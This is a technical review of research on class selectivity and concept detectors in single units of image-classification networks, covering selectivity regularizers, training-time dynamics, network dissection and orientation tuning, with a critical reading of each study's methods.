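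### Promoting selectivity

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. In ResNet-18 the drop was significant at the smallest value tested, α = 0.1, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos considered several explanations for the drop other than selectivity itself.

One possible explanation for the lost accuracy was dead units, which became more common in ResNet-20 as α rose. Leavitt and Morcos retrained the network with leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs instead of zero, so dead units can keep learning. This eliminated the dead units, but accuracy hardly recovered. ResNet-18 also lost accuracy, even though it didn't have a dead-unit problem.

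At α = 0.7, accuracy in ResNet-20 had already fallen by 5 points, but most units were still active on more than 80% of images. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the drop, that units raised their SI by becoming inactive on nearly every image.

The reward does not appear to lock units into the class they first prefer. Leavitt and Morcos found that nearly all units changed their preferred class at least once during training, whatever the value of α. This is weak evidence by itself, because a unit's first preference is largely luck and most units would lose it anyway. But the number of changes also had no consistent relationship with α, and phasing the reward in over the first epochs gave similar results.

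### Does selectivity just move to combinations of units?

The penalty applies only to individual units, so a network could satisfy it by spreading the same selectivity over several. Suppose unit X outputs 3 for teapots and 2 for everything else, while unit Y outputs 2 for teapots and 3 for everything else. With ten classes, their SIs are 0.20 and 0.02. But a unit in the next layer that computes ReLU(X − Y) would output 1 for teapots and 0 for everything else. If the networks met the penalty this way, they would still depend on selectivity, but in a form the SI doesn't measure.

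Leavitt and Morcos first tested this with canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Given two networks' activations on the same images, CCA finds the weighted combinations of units in one network that best match combinations in the other. It ignores rotations and similar mixing of units, so two layers have a distance of zero if they differ only in how such mixing spreads the same information over their units.

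Networks trained from different seeds always differ, so Leavitt and Morcos used the distance between networks trained with the same penalty as a baseline (190 pairs from 20 networks). They compared it with the distance between penalised and ordinary networks (400 pairs). If the penalty only moved selectivity into combinations of units, the two distances should be similar. The distance between penalised and ordinary networks was larger than the baseline at every penalty strength in ResNet-20 and at all but the weakest in ResNet-18, and it grew with the penalty.

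The CCA result shows that the penalty did more than rearrange the same activity. It doesn't show that the penalty removed selectivity, because a penalised network that had learned different features without losing selectivity would also be further from the unpenalised networks.

The second check measures selectivity in the combinations directly. For each layer, Leavitt and Morcos used validation images to search for the set of weighted combinations with the highest average SI, then computed the SI of those combinations on test images. The combinations had to be at right angles to one another so that the search couldn't pick the most selective one repeatedly. The resulting "upper bound" was always higher than the average SI of the units, as expected, but it fell as the penalty grew. It isn't a proven maximum, because the search may have missed a more selective set, and an average could hide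 a few highly selective combinations in a large layer.

This check also covers a simpler way for a network to lower SI without becoming less selective. Adding 10 to every output of a unit with means of 3 and 1 cuts its SI from 0.5 to 0.08, even though the next layer can subtract the 10. Leavitt and Morcos subtracted each combination's lowest value before computing its SI, which removes any added constant. They also trained networks with a penalty on d′, which is unaffected by added constants, and got similar results.

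In the last two convolutional layers, however, the upper bound was nearly the same regardless of the penalty, so combinations of units there could still be about as selective as they would have been without it.

### Why the timing remains open

These experiments show that several convolutional image classifiers can be trained to have far less selective individual units than usual, with little or no loss of accuracy. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) goes further and suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks function. That may be too strong. Even if a network doesn't need to learn a waterfall unit, an AlexNet that has learned one misclassifies many waterfall images when the unit is removed.

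The results also don't show whether selectivity matters at some point during training, because the main experiments kept α constant throughout and the accuracy figures come from a single epoch of each run. If selective units speed up learning in the first few epochs and are redundant afterwards, a network without them would start more slowly, catch up over the rest of its 90 epochs, and finish with the same accuracy.

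There is weak evidence that changing selectivity affects training speed. Ordinary ResNet-18 took 35 epochs to reach 95% of its best accuracy, while networks with α between −2 and 1 took up to 51. But this range includes both penalties and rewards, and a network with a higher best accuracy has a higher target to reach. The learning rate also dropped tenfold at epochs 35 and 50, so the slower networks may simply have reached their targets after the second drop instead of the first.

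Morcos and colleagues repeated their ablations while a network was training on digits. At successive points, they removed increasing numbers of units and found that accuracy became more sensitive to the removals just as the network began to overfit. This measures how much the network relied on its units in general, but not whether it relied on the selective ones.

Ranadive and colleagues point out that Leavitt and Morcos varied the regularizer's timing only by phasing it in gradually over five epochs. Leavitt and Morcos ask why selectivity emerges at all if networks don't need it. It may help early in training, which researchers can test by switching the regularizer on at chosen epochs.

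## ResNet-50 on ImageNet, followed epoch by epoch

Ranadive and colleagues ran this test by switching on the selectivity regularizer at different epochs while training ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also tracked the selectivity of its units through 90 epochs of ordinary training and measured how much accuracy depended on the selective units. Selectivity rose steeply in the first epoch, then fell back in most of the network. Penalising it from the start impaired learning, but penalising it only from the second epoch onward did little harm. They conclude that the network needs selective units early in training, and that by the end it mostly no longer needs those in its early and middle layers. The evidence on timing is fairly strong, but it is less clear that the early penalty impaired learning by removing class selectivity.

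### The rise and fall

ResNet-50 begins with a short convolutional stem, followed by four modules, which Ranadive and colleagues number 4 to 7. Each module is a stack of bottleneck layers. A bottleneck layer passes its input through several convolutions, then adds the input to the result through a skip connection, a path that bypasses the convolutions.

The units are the channels at the output of each bottleneck layer, after the ReLU. A standard ResNet-50 has 15,104 of them. Within a module, each channel combines the same channel from the previous layer with what the new layer adds, so selectivity can carry over from one layer to the next even if the new layer hasn't learned any itself.

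Ranadive and colleagues found that the average selectivity index (SI) rose sharply in every module during the first epoch, then dropped in modules 4 to 6 over the next three to five epochs before slowly levelling off. In module 7, the one nearest the output, it stayed high. They had thought selectivity would most likely follow the same course as accuracy, with a quick rise and then a plateau.

| Module | Bottleneck layers | Channels per layer | SI once settled |
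|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 256 | 0.2–0.3 |
| 5 | 4 | 512 | 0.2–0.3 |
| 6 | 6 | 1,024 | about 0.4 |
| 7 | 3 | 2,048 | about 0.7 |

The module averages hide some differences between layers. In modules 6 and 7, the later bottleneck layers are more selective than the earlier ones, while in module 4 they are less selective.

The epoch-by-epoch plot doesn't show the rise itself, but Ranadive and colleagues also saved the network every 1,000 batches, about ten times per epoch, and report those results in an appendix. SI had risen in all modules after 2,000 batches, about a fifth of the way through the first epoch. It was highest over the first few thousand batches and then began to settle, so the true peak may lie inside the first epoch, where a curve with one point per epoch would miss it. This finer record used batches of 128 images instead of 256, so its step numbers don't carry over directly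 to the main runs.

The early peak in SI is less widespread in smaller ResNets. Ranadive and colleagues repeated the measurement on ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which have fewer layers than ResNet-50 and a quarter as many channels per layer. SI settled at about the same values as in ResNet-50, but only modules 6 and 7 showed the early rise.

### How much of the selectivity could be chance

Ranadive and colleagues don't report a permuted-label baseline, so their curves include whatever selectivity arises by chance. With 50 images per class, a unit without class information would have an SI of about 0.25 if it fired on a third of the images and 0.4 if it fired on an eighth.

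The values in modules 4 and 5 settle low enough that chance could account for much of them. How much depends on how unevenly the channels respond across images. A channel averaged over thousands of positions is rarely zero for a whole image, and Leavitt and Morcos found that nearly all units in ResNet-18 were active on almost every image. If a channel's activations typically vary by only half their mean, the noise floor is about 0.10. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for module 7, because it would require the average unit there to fire on only about 1 image in 50.

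The rise and fall could also come from changes in the selectivity expected by chance, if channels respond very unevenly during the first epoch and more evenly afterwards. Recomputing selectivity with shuffled labels at each saved epoch would show whether this is the case, without any new training.

### Removing selective units at successive epochs

Ranadive and colleagues next tested whether the network relied on its selective units more at some epochs than at others. At each checkpoint, they set more and more of a module's channels to zero, either starting with the most selective or in random order. They scaled accuracy to run from 0 to 100 at every epoch so that they could plot early, less accurate checkpoints alongside later ones. They then added up the scaled accuracies across the removal steps. A lower total means that removing channels reduced accuracy more.

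Here are invented figures with the same pattern as their results for module 6:

| Share of channels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most selective first, early epoch | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| Most selective first, late epoch | 100 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 250 |
| Random order, either epoch | 100 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 150 |

Removing the most selective channels did more damage early in training than late. This effect was strongest in module 6, present in module 4 and less clear in module 5. Removing random channels did about the same damage throughout training, and at every epoch in all three modules it did more damage than removing the most selective ones, even when selectivity peaked. In module 7, removing the most selective channels did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

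The flat curve for random removal may not rule out, as intended, that the network is simply more fragile early in training. Random removal is so damaging that accuracy could be close to its minimum at every epoch. In the invented table, removing half the channels at random already lowers accuracy to 10, so a more fragile early network could not do much worse.

SI also ignores how strongly a channel responds. If the most selective channels had higher average activations early in training than later, setting them to zero would remove more of the signal and do more damage for that reason alone. Comparing them with random channels of the same average activation would be a better control.

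The ablation results are some evidence that rare firing doesn't fully explain the early peak. A channel that fires on few images affects few predictions, so if rare firing were the full explanation, removing the highest-SI channels should do less damage during the peak, but it does more.

### Are late selective units left over from the first epochs?

Ranadive and colleagues call the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network vestiges of early training. Their curves fit this idea, since SI in modules 4 to 6 peaks early and never falls to zero. But the curves are averages, so they don't show whether the units selective at epoch 90 are the same ones that were selective at epoch 1.

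Alternatively, the early selective units may lose their selectivity and others take their place, as happened in Mistry and colleagues' dot-counting network. Leavitt and Morcos saw nearly every unit change its preferred class, which also suggests turnover, although these changes may have happened before selectivity peaked.

A direct test would be to count how many of the units that are selective at epoch 90 had the same preferred class at epoch 1. If all 1,000 preferred classes were equally common, only about 0.1% would match by chance, so even a 5% match rate would be strong evidence that some selectivity persists. The rate would have to be much higher, probably more than half, to justify describing the late selective units in general as vestiges.

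### Was the early network almost linear?

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that early layers become class-selective because a randomly initialised ResNet behaves almost like a linear function, whose outputs are weighted sums of its inputs. Its layers therefore contain much the same information, and all of them learn crude class-selective features together. The later layers can use the early layers' features, which reach them through the skip connections. As training continues, the layers become less alike, and the early ones lose much of their selectivity.

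Their evidence comes from centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers respond to the same images. In its linear form,

CKA = Σ cov(xᵢ, yⱼ)² / √(Σ cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)² · Σ cov(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)

where xᵢ are the units of one layer, yⱼ are those of the other, and each sum runs over all pairs. The covariance, cov, measures how far two units' activations rise and fall together. If each layer has only one unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units. In general it is 1 for layers that differ only by a rotation and an overall scale, and 0 if no unit in one layer is correlated with any in the other.

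Ranadive and colleagues used CKA to compare layers in six networks. Module 4's similarity to both module 7 and the final layer was high for the first few epochs, then fell and stayed low for the rest of training. After the fall, module 4 was most similar to module 5, less similar to module 6 and least similar to module 7.

These results show that the layers are similar early in training, but not that the network is linear. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance, and the next layer copies one of them and drops the rest. That step is linear, but CKA between the two layers is only 1/√100 = 0.1. In a ResNet, each layer adds its result to its input, so if the added part is small, CKA stays high even when that part is highly nonlinear.

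Because the formula squares the covariances, a few highly variable units can also dominate the score. A unit whose activations vary ten times as much as another's counts 10,000 times as much in the sums, so two layers could score high mainly because both respond to overall brightness. A more direct test of linearity would be to fit the best linear prediction of module 7 from module 4 at each epoch and measure how much of module 7's variation it explains.

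The smaller networks are a problem for the hypothesis. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 have fewer nonlinear steps between input and output, so they should be closer to linear than ResNet-50 early in training. If near-linearity made early layers selective, modules 4 and 5 would show the early peak in these networks too, but they don't. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the rise could be weaker because these networks are shallower and have far fewer channels. If so, near-linearity alone isn't enough to produce the peak. They present the explanation as speculation.

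### Switching the penalty on and off

The regularizer is essentially Leavitt and Morcos's design. A negative α penalises average selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. In the main experiments, Ranadive and colleagues penalised only modules 4 to 6, because module 7 has to separate the classes for the output layer. "From epoch 0" means starting with the untrained network, and "from epoch 1" means starting after one full pass through the training images.

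| α | When it was on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | From epoch 0 or epoch 5 | Little difference from ordinary training |
| −5 | From epoch 0 | Worse than starting at epoch 5 |
| −10 or −20 | From epoch 0 | Much worse than starting at epoch 5 |
| −20 | From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | Close to ordinary training |
| −20 | From epoch 0, for 60 epochs | Accuracy never recovered |
| −20 | First four epochs only | Accuracy recovered by epoch 20 |
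| +10 or +20 | First four epochs, modules 4 to 6 | Much worse than ordinary training |
| +1 or +5 | First epoch or first four, all modules | Worse than ordinary training |

At α = −20, a network trained with the penalty suppressing selectivity from epoch 1 onward, after roughly 5,000 updates without it, performs almost as well as one trained normally. Accuracy is substantially worse if the penalty is on from the first update and stays on. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 also did worse with the penalty on from epoch 0 than from epoch 5.

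Ranadive and colleagues point out that Leavitt and Morcos found serious damage at much weaker penalties, between α = −1 and −5 depending on the network, and stress that their own late penalty at −20 did almost none. But the studies differ in more than the delay. Leavitt and Morcos penalised every hidden layer, while Ranadive and colleagues left module 7 alone, partly so that they could use stronger penalties without destroying accuracy. The studies also used different networks and datasets.

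According to the abstract, suppressing selectivity later in training has little effect on final accuracy. But most of the penalised runs stopped at epoch 20, and the longer ones lasted 60 epochs, while the ordinary networks trained for 90. A small difference in accuracy could still appear or disappear over the last 30 epochs.

The run with the penalty on for only the first four epochs is the most important one for the claim that early selectivity is "critical". That network missed the normal selectivity peak but still reached an accuracy similar to that of ordinary training by epoch 20. Early selectivity may speed up learning, or protect the network against a penalty that stays on, but the network can reach that accuracy without it.

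Ranadive and colleagues' network recovered once they removed the penalty, so the effect differs from the critical periods that Achille and colleagues described in 2018. According to *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025), Achille and colleagues argued that blurring a network's training images during the first epochs permanently reduces its performance, much as covering a young animal's eye can permanently harm its vision.

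Rewarding selectivity didn't help either, even when the reward lasted for only one epoch. Ranadive and colleagues take this to mean that the network learns roughly the right amount of selectivity by itself. But weakening selectivity with α = −1 made little difference, so a range of amounts seems acceptable. Strong rewards also pushed SI in modules 4 to 6 close to 1, far above anything in ordinary training, so the harm they did is weak evidence about whether slightly more selectivity would help.

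### What the penalty may really act on

Leavitt and Morcos computed the SI for their regularizer separately on each training batch. Ranadive and colleagues adopted the regularizer but don't say how they computed the SI during training. If they also used single batches, the much larger number of classes in ImageNet makes a big difference:

| Network | Images per batch | Classes | Average images per class |
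|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (Leavitt and Morcos) | 4,096 | 200 | 20 |
| ResNet-50 (Leavitt and Morcos) | 1,400 | 200 | 7 |
| ResNet-20 and VGG-16 (Leavitt and Morcos) | 256 | 10 | 26 |
| ResNet-50 (Ranadive and colleagues) | 256 | 1,000 | 0.26 |

The expected number of different classes in a random batch of 256 ImageNet images is

1,000 × (1 − 0.999²⁵⁶) = 226

and about 88% of those classes have just one image in the batch. A unit's "preferred class" is then usually the class of whichever image happened to activate it most.

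Suppose one unit fires on a random tenth of all images, and another fires on every image from 100 of the 1,000 classes. The second unit carries a good deal of class information and the first carries none. Over the 50,000 validation images, the first has an SI of 0.44 and the second has an SI of 0.82. In a batch with one image per class, both fire on about a tenth of the images, so each has a largest class mean of 1 and a mean of about 0.1 for the rest. Both units then have an SI of 0.82 and receive the same penalty.

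In such a batch, each class mean is the activation for one image, so shuffling the labels would leave the penalty unchanged. The regularizer would penalise any unit that responds much more strongly to some images than to the average image, whether or not those images share a class. For example, it would penalise both a zebra detector and a stripe detector that responds to zebras, tigers and deckchairs.

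The result also depends on how the code treats the roughly 774 classes missing from the batch. For a unit that fires at random on half of all images, the batch SI is about 0.33 if the code ignores missing classes, but 0.80 if it gives each a mean of zero.

*Feature contamination* (2024) computes a very similar index on the ImageNet validation set in batches of 1,024, but averages each class mean over all the batches before choosing the largest. This largely avoids the problem when measuring a finished network. A regularizer could similarly keep a running average of each class mean during training, although the older values would come from slightly different weights.

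Even if the penalty acted on single batches, it reduced the SI that Ranadive and colleagues measured on the validation images and prevented the early peak. But it may also have suppressed other useful responses, so we can't attribute the lower accuracy to the lost class selectivity alone. The difference in timing still needs an explanation, because the same penalty did little harm after the first epoch.

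### Lost selectivity or a disturbed start

One possible explanation is that early training is easy to disrupt. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) describes several changes in the first iterations or epochs, including the appearance of small subnetworks that can learn the task by themselves. A strong penalty during that period could harm the network even if selectivity is unimportant.

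At α = −20, an average SI of 0.35 in the penalised modules adds 7 to the loss. This is about the same as the classification loss of a network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes (ln 1,000, or 6.9). The weights change according to the slope of each term rather than its size, but the penalty is clearly large enough to compete with learning the classes. By epoch 5 the classification loss has fallen, so the same penalty introduced then is larger relative to it, yet does little harm. The penalty's strength alone therefore can't explain the damage, and something about the untrained network must make it more vulnerable.

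Regularizers that have nothing to do with class selectivity show a similar dependence on timing. Golatkar and colleagues reported in 2019 that weight decay and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) affect a network mainly through the early phase of training, and that adding or removing them later made little difference. Sensitivity in the first epochs is therefore not, by itself, evidence that class selectivity matters then.

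Leavitt and Morcos also found signs of disruption when they rewarded selectivity. Phasing in the reward over five epochs slightly reduced the drop in accuracy, and they attribute part of the drop to the regularizer forcing the network into poor solutions early in training. Most of the drop remained, though, and that experiment promoted selectivity instead of suppressing it.

Ranadive and colleagues looked for other effects of the penalty by counting how often the network predicted each class on the validation images. An even spread would give each class 50 predictions. In the early epochs, the network penalised from the start concentrated its predictions on a few classes more than the ordinary network did, and rewarding selectivity had a similar effect. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that a network without selective units has trouble learning and defaults to predicting a few classes. But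 a network that has learned less for any reason might do the same, so comparing the two networks at equal accuracy would be better than comparing them at the same epoch. The comparison also used only two networks.

A penalty computed with shuffled labels would be the best control for disrupted training. It would act on the same layers from the same starting point, with its strength adjusted to match, but would have no systematic connection to the classes. This requires many images per class in each batch, for example 16 images from each of 16 classes, because shuffling makes almost no difference when most classes have only one image in the batch. The classification loss could still use ordinary batches. If the penalty with true labels slowed learning and the shuffled one didn't, that would be good evidence that the network needs class selectivity early on. If both slowed it equally, the cause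 would be the disruption.

ResNet-18 offers another test, because its modules 4 and 5 have no early selectivity peak in ordinary training. If a penalty on those two modules alone still impaired learning when switched on at epoch 0, but not at epoch 1, removing a peak couldn't explain the harm. Ranadive and colleagues report only that the penalty as a whole harmed ResNet-18, and that harm may have come from module 6, where the peak does occur.

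Researchers could also measure how far the weights move under the penalty. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) uses "layer rotation", the angle-based distance between a layer's weights and their starting values, to identify critical periods. It finds that larger rotations go with better performance on new images. If penalising modules 4 to 6 from epoch 0 also reduced rotation in the unpenalised module 7, the penalty would be disturbing much more than the units whose selectivity it suppresses. Module 7 could also rotate less because it depends on selective features from the earlier modules, so the comparison would again need the shuffled-label penalty.

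## Concept and orientation detectors followed through training

Most of the measures so far compare a unit's activity across the network's output classes, so they can misdescribe a unit that responds to something else. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found such a unit in a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer responds to airplanes, although the network has no airplane class. A threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet photographs with a balanced accuracy of 85.6% (chance is 50%).

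Five of the 365 classes relate to aviation: airfields, airport terminals, hangars, landing decks and runways. If unit 150 responded almost equally to those five and to nothing else, its selectivity index (SI) would be about 0.98, and its preferred class would be whichever of the five drew a slightly stronger response. An airplane detector could therefore be mistaken for a runway detector. The index can also understate how selective a unit is for a concept that many classes share. If trees appeared equally often in 150 of the 365 classes and never in the others, a tree detector's SI would be only 0.42, even if it responded to every tree.

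Removing a few units like these can make the network much worse at recognising a class. The four units most important for recognising ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0% (chance is again 50%). Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, but accuracy over all 365 classes fell by less than a percentage point. Bau, Zhu and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on validation images, so luck in the ranking doesn't explain it.

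### Scoring a unit pixel by pixel

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) finds such units automatically by comparing where a unit is active with where each concept appears in the image.

1. Take images in which each pixel has labels. Their collection, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours.
2. Run the images through the network and keep the unit's whole activation map instead of averaging it.
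3. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all images.
4. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask.
5. For each concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU): the number of pixels in both the mask and the concept, divided by the number in at least one of them.
6. Label the unit with its highest-scoring concept, and count it as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

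If a unit's mask covers 500 pixels, lamps cover 1,500 and the two overlap on 200, the IoU is 200 / (500 + 1,500 − 200) = 0.11. Each unit has its own threshold, so doubling all of its activations during training would leave the mask unchanged.

A cutoff of 0.04 is much easier to reach for some concepts than for others. With a mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels:

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Share of the mask that must fall on it |
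|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 9% | 73% |
| 12.5% | 100% |

A unit can therefore count as a lamp detector even if over 90% of its mask lies on other things, while a unit that responds to a widespread colour may not count as a detector. An unrelated mask of this size would typically have an IoU below 0.005, so 0.04 is well above chance for any one concept. But the label is the best match among 1,197 concepts, some with only ten images, so a chance match is more likely than that comparison suggests. Gale and colleagues found low precision for supposed bus detectors that had been identified with a similar overlap score.

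People also found the labels less convincing in early layers. Among the AlexNet units that raters could interpret, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, conv5, but only 37% in the first. They accepted 91% of the descriptions written by other people in conv5 and 82% in the first layer.

### Do the detectors depend on the unit axes?

Following single units makes sense only if they are more meaningful than random mixtures of units. A layer of 256 units represents each position in an image as a point in a 256-dimensional space, with one axis per unit. A mixture of units is another direction in that space, so if most directions matched some concept, single units would not be special.

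Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the conv5 activations of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Each unit in the rotated layer is a weighted sum of all 256 original units, with weights typically about 1/16 in magnitude. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

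The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can undo it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also checked that a network can learn from a rotated layer. They retrained the later layers of an AlexNet to classify 365 kinds of scene, and accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

The detectors therefore depend on the unit axes, but the information in the layer does not. A moderate fall in IoU can push many units below the cutoff at once, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how much alignment was lost. Bau and colleagues rotated only trained networks. Repeating the rotation at each checkpoint would show when individual units start to match concepts better than random combinations of units do.

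Batch normalization has an effect similar to rotation. An AlexNet trained with it had far fewer detectors but slightly higher accuracy, 50.5% instead of 50.0%. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization lets the axes rotate more easily during training. Morcos and colleagues' finding that batch normalization lowers SI while raising mutual information fits this explanation.

### When detectors appear

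Bau and colleagues dissected conv5 of the Places205 AlexNet at successive points in training. Object and part detectors began to appear at about 10,000 iterations, which is roughly one pass through the training set at 256 images per iteration. Three repeat runs from different random initializations ended with similar numbers of detectors.

Some units settled on a concept much earlier. Of the six units that Zhou, Bau and colleagues traced, unit 138 already detected snowy mountains at iteration 2,446. Units 74 and 108 both detected roads before one switched to cars and the other to airplanes. A class-only index could have missed both changes, because highway scenes contain roads and cars, and runway scenes contain tarmac and airplanes. Each unit could have kept the same preferred class and nearly the same SI throughout.

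The order in which units learn different kinds of concept is less settled. Bau and colleagues found no evidence that conv5 units detect textures or materials before they detect objects or parts. Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, do report such an order in the last block of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. After one epoch, its units responded to lines, patterns and textures, including one unit that best matched "zigzagged". Object and scene detectors appeared only later.

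Khan and colleagues mainly used CLIP-Dissect, which names a unit's concept with the help of a model trained on images and text, but they saw the same order with network dissection, so the labelling method alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The two groups also studied different networks, and Bau and colleagues counted only units above the cutoff, whereas Khan and colleagues also plotted each unit by its similarity to every concept, however weak. A unit that responds faintly to zigzags and later becomes a strong staircase detector would at first look like a texture unit in that plot, but Bau and colleagues would not yet count it as a detector. Three snapshots, after epochs 0, 10 and 39, are also too few to show how most units got from one concept to the next.

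Both methods are limited by a fixed list of concepts. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) do without such a list in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*. They place units close together if the same images activate them strongly, then look at image patches to see what they have in common. For the "bow tie" class, they found units that had changed from detecting abstract patterns to detecting hands, necks and faces. Over 70% of the bow-tie photographs show a person wearing one, so a class-only index might record a unit that had come to detect necks as becoming more selective for bow ties.

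Park and colleagues measure the importance of a change as the share of the class's images for which the class score would rise if the layer's activations moved slightly in the direction of the unit's later activations. This tests only a small step from the earlier network, so it may not predict the effect of the whole change.

### Units that change concept in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a new task. Zhou, Bau and colleagues fine-tuned an AlexNet trained on ImageNet objects on the scenes of Places365, then did the same in reverse. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 detected the same concept before and after the network moved from objects to scenes, and 135 did when it moved from scenes to objects.

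In the move to scenes, two dog detectors became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. Unit 15 went from white dogs to waterfalls, with "white" and "crystalline" as its best labels along the way. Zhou, Bau and colleagues sorted the 117 units that changed by what the old and new concepts had in common:

| Similarity between old and new concept | Units |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
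| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| No clear pattern | 8 |

The table suggests that fine-tuning mostly redirects what a unit already responds to. But two concepts picked at random would sometimes share a colour or texture too, and the paper gives no baseline for how often. It also doesn't show how many units would have changed their label if the network had continued training on its original images. A unit with an IoU of 0.051 for dogs and 0.050 for horses could swap labels after a tiny change in its weights.

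A class-only index has a more basic problem here, because fine-tuning replaces the list of classes. Suppose ImageNet is the probe set throughout. A unit that detected all dogs would start with an SI near 0.8, because ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds, and its preferred class would be an arbitrary breed. If the unit then switched to detecting horses, the index could record that it was no longer selective for that breed, but ImageNet might have no suitable class for horses. If the new scene classes were used instead, the unit might look like a weak pasture detector.

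### Orientation selectivity in a vision transformer

Edges are even further from output classes than dogs or necks. IRIS measures selectivity for them with gratings, which are patches of parallel stripes. It uses 36 orientations, five stripe widths and four stripe positions, for 720 images in all. Its training study follows the neurons in the transformer's feedforward layers, using their activations after the GELU nonlinearity, averaged over the image.

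For each unit, stripe width and orientation, *IRIS* takes the root mean square of the responses to the four stripe positions, so it doesn't matter exactly where the stripes fall. It then subtracts the smallest response from the whole curve and computes the orientation selectivity index:

OSI = |Σₖ r(θₖ) e^(2iθₖ)| / Σₖ r(θₖ)

where r(θₖ) is the remaining response to orientation θₖ. The top of the formula treats each response as an arrow pointing in the direction 2θ and measures the length of their sum. The angle is doubled because stripes turned by 180° look the same. If the unit responds to just one orientation, all the length lies in one arrow and the OSI is 1. If the response falls smoothly, as a cosine wave, from its peak to zero at right angles, the OSI is 0.5. Each unit keeps the stripe width that gives it the highest OSI.

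The IRIS training study includes a permuted-label baseline, which shuffles the orientation labels and picks the best of the five stripe widths again after each shuffle. A unit counts as orientation-selective at p < 0.05.

The test is a poor measure of how strongly a unit depends on orientation. Because the minimum response is subtracted, a unit whose responses range from 10.0 to 10.1 gets the same OSI as one whose responses range from 0 to 10, if their curves have the same shape. Shuffling also makes a smooth curve jagged, which lowers its OSI. A cosine-shaped curve has an OSI of 0.5, but its shuffled versions would stay below about 0.25 in 95% of cases, even with five stripe widths to choose from. Since the network has no noise, a unit can pass with a very faint dependence on orientation, as long as it is smooth.

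Random weights can produce tuning this faint, so the second baseline in IRIS, an untrained network measured in the same way, is essential. In OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, the shallow layers were the most orientation-selective and reached their mature level very early in training. The deep layers gradually lost selectivity and ended below the untrained baseline.

The deep layers still contain information about orientation despite the loss. In every layer of every model where IRIS tested it, a linear readout from the whole layer explained more than 95% of the variation in orientation. As in the rotation test, information can remain in a layer after single units stop showing it clearly.

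*Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) found a stronger contrast between trained and untrained transformers when it compared how similarly each whole layer responds to different line orientations. Untrained transformers had no oriented-edge representation in any layer, but early layers developed one after training on retinal waves, the patterns of spontaneous activity in the eye before birth. A layer without this representation can still contain many units that pass the IRIS shuffle test, because weak tuning in single units need not determine which images produce similar responses across the layer.

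OpenCLIP learns to match images with captions, so it has no fixed output classes from which to compute a selectivity index (SI). A researcher could still compute SI values from ImageNet labels, but edges of every orientation occur in nearly every class. The index would probably stay near its noise floor in the shallow layers even as their units became tuned to orientation. In deep layers, it might rise as units began to represent the content of images, but it would not show that the same units were losing their orientation tuning.

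### Selectivity that training removes

Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, measured several kinds of low-level information in single units of two VGG-16 networks, one trained on ImageNet and one with random weights. They recorded the responses of up to 250 units per layer to 1,500 photographs. Within each unit's receptive field (the part of the image that can affect it), they computed four properties: brightness, contrast, the direction of the strongest edge, and the directions of the two strongest edges, which stand in for a corner.

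Their measure is mutual information divided by the entropy of the property:

U = I(X; Y) / H(X)

where X is the property and Y the unit's activation. U is 1 if the activation fully determines the property and 0 if the two are unrelated.

Training greatly reduced brightness information in the first layer. Random weights in a small filter often have mostly the same sign, so the output follows the overall brightness. If the weights add up to 2, raising every pixel by 10 raises the output by 20. In trained filters, the positive and negative weights balance, and if they add up to zero, the same change has no effect.

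Contrast information was higher in the early layers of the trained network than in those of the random network, peaked in the third convolutional layer, and then fell below the random network's level. Edge-direction information peaked in the fifth layer and then also fell below the random network's level. Corner information peaked in the fifth layer too, but declined more slowly.

Muratore and colleagues tested whether deeper layers lose this information simply because their units respond to larger parts of the image. They built hybrid networks, with trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights after it. Contrast information kept rising through the random convolutional layers, so its loss in the fully trained network comes from training. Information about edge direction dropped sharply even through random layers, but not as far as in the trained network, so both training and architecture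 contribute to that loss. The study compares fully trained networks with random ones, so it doesn't show when during training the information disappears.

In the trained network, category information stayed low for about half the depth, then rose in the last convolutional layers and jumped in the fully connected ones. An index that measured only class selectivity would therefore have shown little change in the early layers, even though training had removed brightness information there and added information about contrast and edges.

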